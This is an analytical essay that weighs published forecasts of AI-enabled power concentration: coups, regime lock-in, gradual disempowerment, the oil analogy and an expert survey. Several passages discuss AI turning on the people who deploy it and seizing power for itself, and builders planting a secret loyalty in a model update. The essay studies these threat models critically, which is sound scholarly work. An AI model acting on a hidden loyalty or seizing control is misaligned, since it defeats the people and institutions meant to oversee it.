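80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might "simply remove mitigations that others have put in place". It also points out that a safeguard against one group can help another. If officials oversee AI companies more closely, for example, executives will find it harder to seize power, but officials may find it easier.

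Davidson and colleagues agree that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but they claim that some, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, "cannot be unilaterally removed". This is too confident, because a leader doesn't need to remove a safeguard if he can buy a product that lacks it. In 2026 the US government failed to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, so it used other companies' models instead.

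Some of their other proposals seem more likely to last. They want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and they don't want any one person to command enough autonomous weapons for a coup. They also suggest, more tentatively, that only human soldiers should be allowed to act against a domestic uprising. Like the more durable limits on gun records and face scans, these rules restrict specific actions. Officers might also be strong defenders of the rules, because they have an obvious interest in not being replaced.

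MacAskill and Moorhouse say that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, "are only feasible if we work on them before the intelligence explosion occurs". That is probably true, but an early agreement must last through a period in which they expect nearly everything else to change. They also doubt that existing institutions will cope.

In these forecasts, the people seizing power need AI that does what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a dictator's robots as "designed to follow orders with total loyalty". Elsewhere they discuss AI that escapes human control, but mostly as a separate danger. 80,000 Hours connects the two dangers, noting that people may hesitate to attempt a coup with AI "because the AI might turn on them".

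Davidson and colleagues consider this possibility too. They think that a coup with treacherous AI "might well temporarily succeed", until the AI seizes power for itself. But their two main outcomes, in which either the plotters or the AI ends up in charge, leave out many ordinary failures. For example, the robots might recognise the wrong commander, act on an old map or stop when a general uses the off switch. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems will, by default, have less context than people and be easier to fool. Both the plotters and their opponents could take advantage of this.

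The forecast is still worrying despite such errors, because a coup that goes wrong can kill many people. But the errors should deter some plotters, who can't easily rehearse a coup and may get only one attempt. Davidson and colleagues make the related point that a coup would be much less risky if someone could first work out which AI systems would support it.

The forecasts also do poorly on the tests for telling an early forecast from a wrong one. Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but give no probability of a coup by any date. People could easily agree that a coup had happened, but they could worry about a secret loyalty for decades without finding out whether it existed. 80,000 Hours cites a more useful figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Anyone can check that forecast, though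 such a weapon is a long way from an automated army.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime's rule, that can no longer be reversed. Forecasters who wrongly predict lock-in treat a defeat as final, which is the opposite of treating a policy victory as permanent. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued in *Commentary* that recent history gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. By the end of 1989 most communist governments in Eastern Europe had fallen.

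People who expect AI to cause lock-in have a better argument than that dictatorships have lasted a long time before. They list the usual reasons why regimes fall and explain how AI could remove each one:

| What usually ends a regime | How AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers and officials desert | AI enforcers are copies of one loyal model | Someone tampers with the model, or an update goes wrong |
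| People strike or revolt | The regime no longer needs their work, and machines can put down a revolt | The machines fail, or the rulers disagree about using them |
| The ruler dies | AI carries on with the ruler's aims | Nobody can be sure what the ruler would have wanted in a new situation |
| Foreign countries defeat it | One country dominates the world | It never achieves such dominance, or later loses it |

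This argument is strongest on copying. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that religions and constitutions last for centuries partly because people can copy their texts exactly. But readers still change their minds about what a text means. The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and ruled against it in public schools in 1954, although the relevant clause had not changed. A regime that saved a perfectly loyal AI model could copy the reader as well as the text, regularly replacing all its AI officials with fresh copies so that none of them ever drifted.

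Lock-in still requires much more than a stable dictatorship. A regime with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of surviving about 14 years. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 1%, the regime has an even chance of surviving about 69 years, which would be terrible for the people living under it but isn't lock-in. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the regime would have to keep its yearly chance of collapse under about one in 9,500. It would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

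A saved model also becomes outdated, so a regime that never updates its AI may fall behind a rival or meet a problem the model can't handle. If the regime does update, it has to trust the person or AI building the new version, and that builder could insert a secret loyalty to someone else. If there are two updates a year and each has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that eventually brings down the regime, the chance of getting through 50 years without such a flaw is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Better testing could make the risk much smaller, but the ruler would need the same kind of auditors that Davidson and colleagues recommend to democracies.

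Other countries are probably the biggest obstacle. Davidson and colleagues accept that outside powers could prevent lock-in if the plotters controlled only one country. They add that countries might sign treaties not to interfere with one another, and use AI to make those treaties unbreakable. Without such treaties, the plotters would need to dominate the world. A coup in the country with the best AI might lead to that, but only if its lead was very large.

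None of the three texts presents lock-in as certain. 80,000 Hours comes closest, calling an extreme concentration of power "probably" hard to reverse. That seems reasonable if power is already as concentrated as the profile describes, with nearly all economic and military work automated. It would be a mistake to say the same of just any authoritarian's election win or any company's lead in AI. The mistake could also be dangerous, because people who think the first winner will rule forever have a strong reason to seize power before anyone else does. 80,000 Hours lists such a scramble among the ways that warnings about power concentration could backfire.

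### Keeping records and doing the work

People who make these forecasts have a good answer to comparisons with the critics of 1966. Mainframes stored records and did calculations, but officials still had to read the printouts and police officers had to make the arrests. AI could do that work too. 80,000 Hours writes that AI differs from earlier technology because it could "automate many kinds of human labour at once". The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. If AI could replace most of them, the leaders of such organizations would have far fewer people to persuade.

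East Germany's government fell despite its extensive records on its citizens. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and files on millions of people. This was close to what Americans feared from the National Data Center, though most of the files were on paper. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces had prepared to stop them but stood aside, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Machines that obeyed every order might have kept the government in power for longer. But such machines are of limited use when leaders can't decide whether to use force, and local leaders in Leipzig hesitated and got no clear order from Berlin. The Soviet Union was also unwilling to send troops to help.

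The best evidence against the mainframe forecasts may not apply to AI. Kraemer and Dutton found that computers mostly strengthened whoever already controlled a city government. Those governments still depended on planners, department heads and clerks, who could bargain over how to use the computers. If AI did nearly all of these people's work, the 1976 results would be a poor guide to its effect on who holds power.

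However, not all the mainframe forecasts were about records. Leavitt and Whisler expected middle managers to lose their influence because computers would replace them and senior executives would no longer need them. This is the same mechanism on a smaller scale, and it often failed. Some managers found new work when computers took over their old tasks, and some used their control of computing to get more staff. If AI is better than people at everything, there might be no new work to find. Control of the technology might protect people for longer, because generals, civil servants and engineers will help to decide what AI their organisations buy and what it may do without them, and they will make many of those decisions while their cooperation is still needed.

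## Forecasts of gradual disempowerment, and forecasts that institutions will adapt

Generals, civil servants and engineers could also give up their influence without anyone seizing it. If AI is cheaper and better than their staff, they may replace a few people each year, for a good reason each time, until hardly anyone is left who could refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control of their future in this way, without a coup or a rebellious AI, if organisations follow their incentives.

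### How societies could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start by noting that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems can't function without them. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, and a company that nobody will work for has to close. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

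In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. The forecast for the economy has four steps:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more and more jobs, and companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't.
2. Workers and employers see this coming and invest less in skills, which makes people easier to replace.
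3. Less of the economy's income goes to wages, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want.
4. Companies use their growing profits to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more automation.

In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A few years of rising wages would therefore not show that the forecast was wrong.

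Culture also depends on people. An idea that destroyed everyone who believed it used to die out with them, but AI could keep such ideas alive by writing and spreading them itself. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like an emotional and hostile character that called itself Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their articles became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Nobody had decided that Sydney should spread this way, though it did little harm.

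States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. AI could eventually do all of this work and provide the tax revenue. The government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while deciding less and less. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and humanity might die out.

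The weakest step is probably the claim that people who resist the pressure to adopt AI "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". That is plausible for a company with many competitors, but governments face less of this pressure, since hardly any country has disappeared through conquest since 1945 and badly run ones can last for decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving when it could do 70% of jobs, employers would still need people for the rest.

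### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Drago and Laine expect the change to begin in large companies with office jobs. A company would first hire fewer junior staff because AI can do their work, then lay off the ones it has, and then replace managers layer by layer. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to reduce middle management, whereas Drago and Laine expect AI to start with junior staff. They accept that regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical managers could slow this.

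Once AI can do nearly all paid work, anyone with money can pay for AI instead of hiring people. An investor today has to find talented staff, who are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for just anyone. With AI, the investor could run as many copies of the best researcher as the available chips allow. Money would then let its owners do much more than it does now, while those who had only their work would lose their main source of power.

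Governments would then get most of their revenue from AI companies and have less reason to invest in citizens. Suppose a year of school costs the government $15,000 per child and raises that child's lifetime earnings by $100,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $30,000, or twice what it spent. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $25,000, the government gets back $7,500, or half of what it spent.

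Rentier states, which live on revenue from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on people's work, already have this problem. Their citizens tend to do worse than people in countries with more varied economies, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reach shares like those of oil in Norway and Saudi Arabia, what Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse" may have begun.

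Norway is also the best-known counter-example. It has saved more than $300,000 of oil money per citizen, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite research that oil made most countries less democratic, but not those where democracy was already fairly strong. This is encouraging for other old democracies, but Norway still needs its people, whose work pays for much of what oil doesn't. Its example shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but not what would happen if citizens could contribute only their votes.

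Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more revealing pair. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both came to earn about $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by how much rulers feared a revolt, because those who did provided hospitals and schools to win support. AI could weaken this motive, because a ruler with automated police has less to fear.

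Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that, over the long run, it generally doesn't. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over foreign oil companies and kept more of the profits. If they are right, who receives the money matters a great deal. Private companies would earn most AI profits first, and a government that has to tax them may become more dependent on those companies rather than independent of everyone.

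Pensioners show that a democracy can treat people well for decades after it has stopped needing their work. Social Security and Medicare, the American programmes for pensions and for older people's health care, account for about a third of federal spending, although most recipients no longer work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. But pensioners also live among workers who pay for those benefits, love their parents and expect to be old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would be enough to protect people if nearly everyone's work were no longer needed.

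The oil comparison therefore supports only part of the forecast. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work loses one reason to treat them well, but the counter-examples show that other reasons can be enough.

### Incentives and the five mistakes

| Mistake | Kulveit and colleagues | Drago and Laine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring who holds power from how computers are built | Avoided | Partly repeated |
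| Watching for a single central file | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Expecting the state to take data by compulsion | Avoided | Not applicable |
| Treating an early policy victory as permanent | Avoided | Avoided |
| Assuming that systems work as designed | Partly repeated | Partly repeated |

Both forecasts account for voluntary adoption, one of the mainframe era's biggest omissions. Newspapers in 1966 imagined a government imposing computers on an unwilling public. In the AI forecasts, companies buy AI to save money, officials use it to work faster, and lonely people talk to it because they find it patient. Paul Armer's forecast about electronic payments also relied on voluntary adoption.

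But a forecaster can identify the incentives correctly and still predict the wrong outcome, as Leavitt and Whisler did when they gave too little weight to what middle managers wanted. People whose jobs are at risk from AI include lawyers, doctors and civil servants, who are organised and help to write the rules.

Drago and Laine partly repeat the inference from hardware. They expect a few companies and states to control AI because building it takes so much capital, although open-weight models have stayed within about a year of the best models at a fraction of the cost. They also want to spread AI widely so that ordinary people keep some power. This would help people who can earn a living with AI, but big companies could still run far more copies of it.

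Kulveit and colleagues are unusually realistic about rules. They expect limits on AI to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. This fits what happened to the Privacy Act and many recent AI rules.

Drago and Laine make nearly the opposite mistake when they suggest that inequalities of power could become "immutable". Kulveit and colleagues cite a good counter-example from Millidge. England's landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Drago and Laine could answer that the entrepreneurs succeeded through their own talent, which AI would make worthless. Talent may become worthless once AI can do everything, but many new winners could emerge before then.

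Both forecasts also assume that surveillance will work well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could stop any challenge "long before it materializes", and Drago and Laine expect governments with advanced AI to notice nearly every serious threat. Neither forecast depends entirely on this assumption, because a government that doesn't need its citizens could neglect them even if it watched them badly, as Equatorial Guinea's did. But a state that can't predict protests still has a reason to avoid provoking them, so surveillance errors would leave people with more influence than either forecast implies.

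### Forecasts that institutions will adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that might take over.

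Electricity shows how slowly a technology can take effect. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s. Their owners first had to replace one big steam engine with many small motors and rearrange the building around them. By this reasoning, an AI model that can do an accountant's work changes little until companies, clients and regulators have worked out how to rely on it.

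Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate this position for a time of much more capable models. They call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it will speed up its own development. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than model capabilities do.

Neely (2026) uses medicine as an example in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. An AI that discovered it in a day would cut the total from twelve years to seven, and any further gain would have to come from changing the trials.

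The same checks apply to these forecasts:

| Mistake | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kapoor and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring who holds power from how computers are built | Avoided | Avoided |
| Watching for a single central file | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Expecting the state to take data by compulsion | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Treating an early policy victory as permanent | Partly repeated | Avoided |
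| Assuming that systems work as designed | Partly repeated | Avoided |

The forecast in the 2025 essay assumes partly that existing rules and habits will slow AI down where mistakes are dangerous. But governments can remove such rules, and officials don't always wait for a system to become reliable. DHS launched the new SAVE although staff knew the data were often out of date, and the US military came to depend on Claude within about two years.

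Kapoor and colleagues have a good reply to the criticism that they assume institutions will last. They call institutions "an important source of stability" but add that these "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". They also consider resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks, which implies that they expect some safeguards to fail.

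Their reforms could still conflict with each other, because a slow procedure can both hold up progress and limit power. If DHS had given the public notice and time to comment on SAVE, the system would have launched later, but opponents could have raised the problem of outdated records before it did. Neely acknowledges that organisations in a hurry may break controls they later wish they had kept. Reformers who want faster institutions therefore need to decide which delays protect people.

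Slow change also doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who expect disempowerment to be gradual. The two camps disagree more about what institutions will do with the time than about the speed of change. Robodebt is evidence for both sides. Australia's courts and public stopped an unlawful system, but only after three years of criticism, even though anyone could understand the error. Institutions might take longer to notice a slow loss of influence that makes most people richer.

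*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, suggests that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true, and the reply's author admits to sharing that wish. The wish may explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence for or against the essay's argument.

Comparing AI to oil or electricity can mislead. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn of an "analogy trap" in which lawmakers treat AI as a familiar product or as infrastructure and overlook the power that some systems exercise themselves. They would treat such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This is also an analogy, but it draws attention to decisions that no person makes.

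### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

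Experts estimated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralization. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones that are worth their cost. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm, the worst level, for four of the risks.

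| Risk | Without new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralization had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the top score of 3.49. When all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. They expected safeguards to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about two-fifths for power centralization and by more than half for competition.

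So people who study AI risks take this one seriously and expect it to be hard to fix. But the 18% is an average, and Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They set no test for consensus on severity. They name power centralization among the risks with more disagreement, because there are no past cases to count. The 95% confidence interval, from 12.1% to 24.8%, indicates how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right.

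It is also unclear what the 18% is a probability of, because experts who gave the same answer could have had completely different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues' definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Harm counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs over $100 billion or leads to "authoritarian lock-in", among other possibilities. In the written comments, one expert worried that AI companies would sell data to a government for surveillance, and another that big companies would drive start-ups out of business.

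The experts may also have been more worried than most of their colleagues. Some put themselves forward, and only a fifth of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through other participants, completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The specialists may still be right, since superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did.

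The survey is also not independent evidence for gradual disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' paper to help explain why power centralization might persist. One expert used the phrase "gradual disempowerment" to justify a 10% chance of catastrophe from a separate risk, the loss of human agency. Experts who have read the same forecasts may agree because the forecasts are convincing, but they will also tend to share any framing errors in them. Mainframe-era writers who agreed that centralizing computers saved money were largely right, but the savings were a poor guide to who would gain power.
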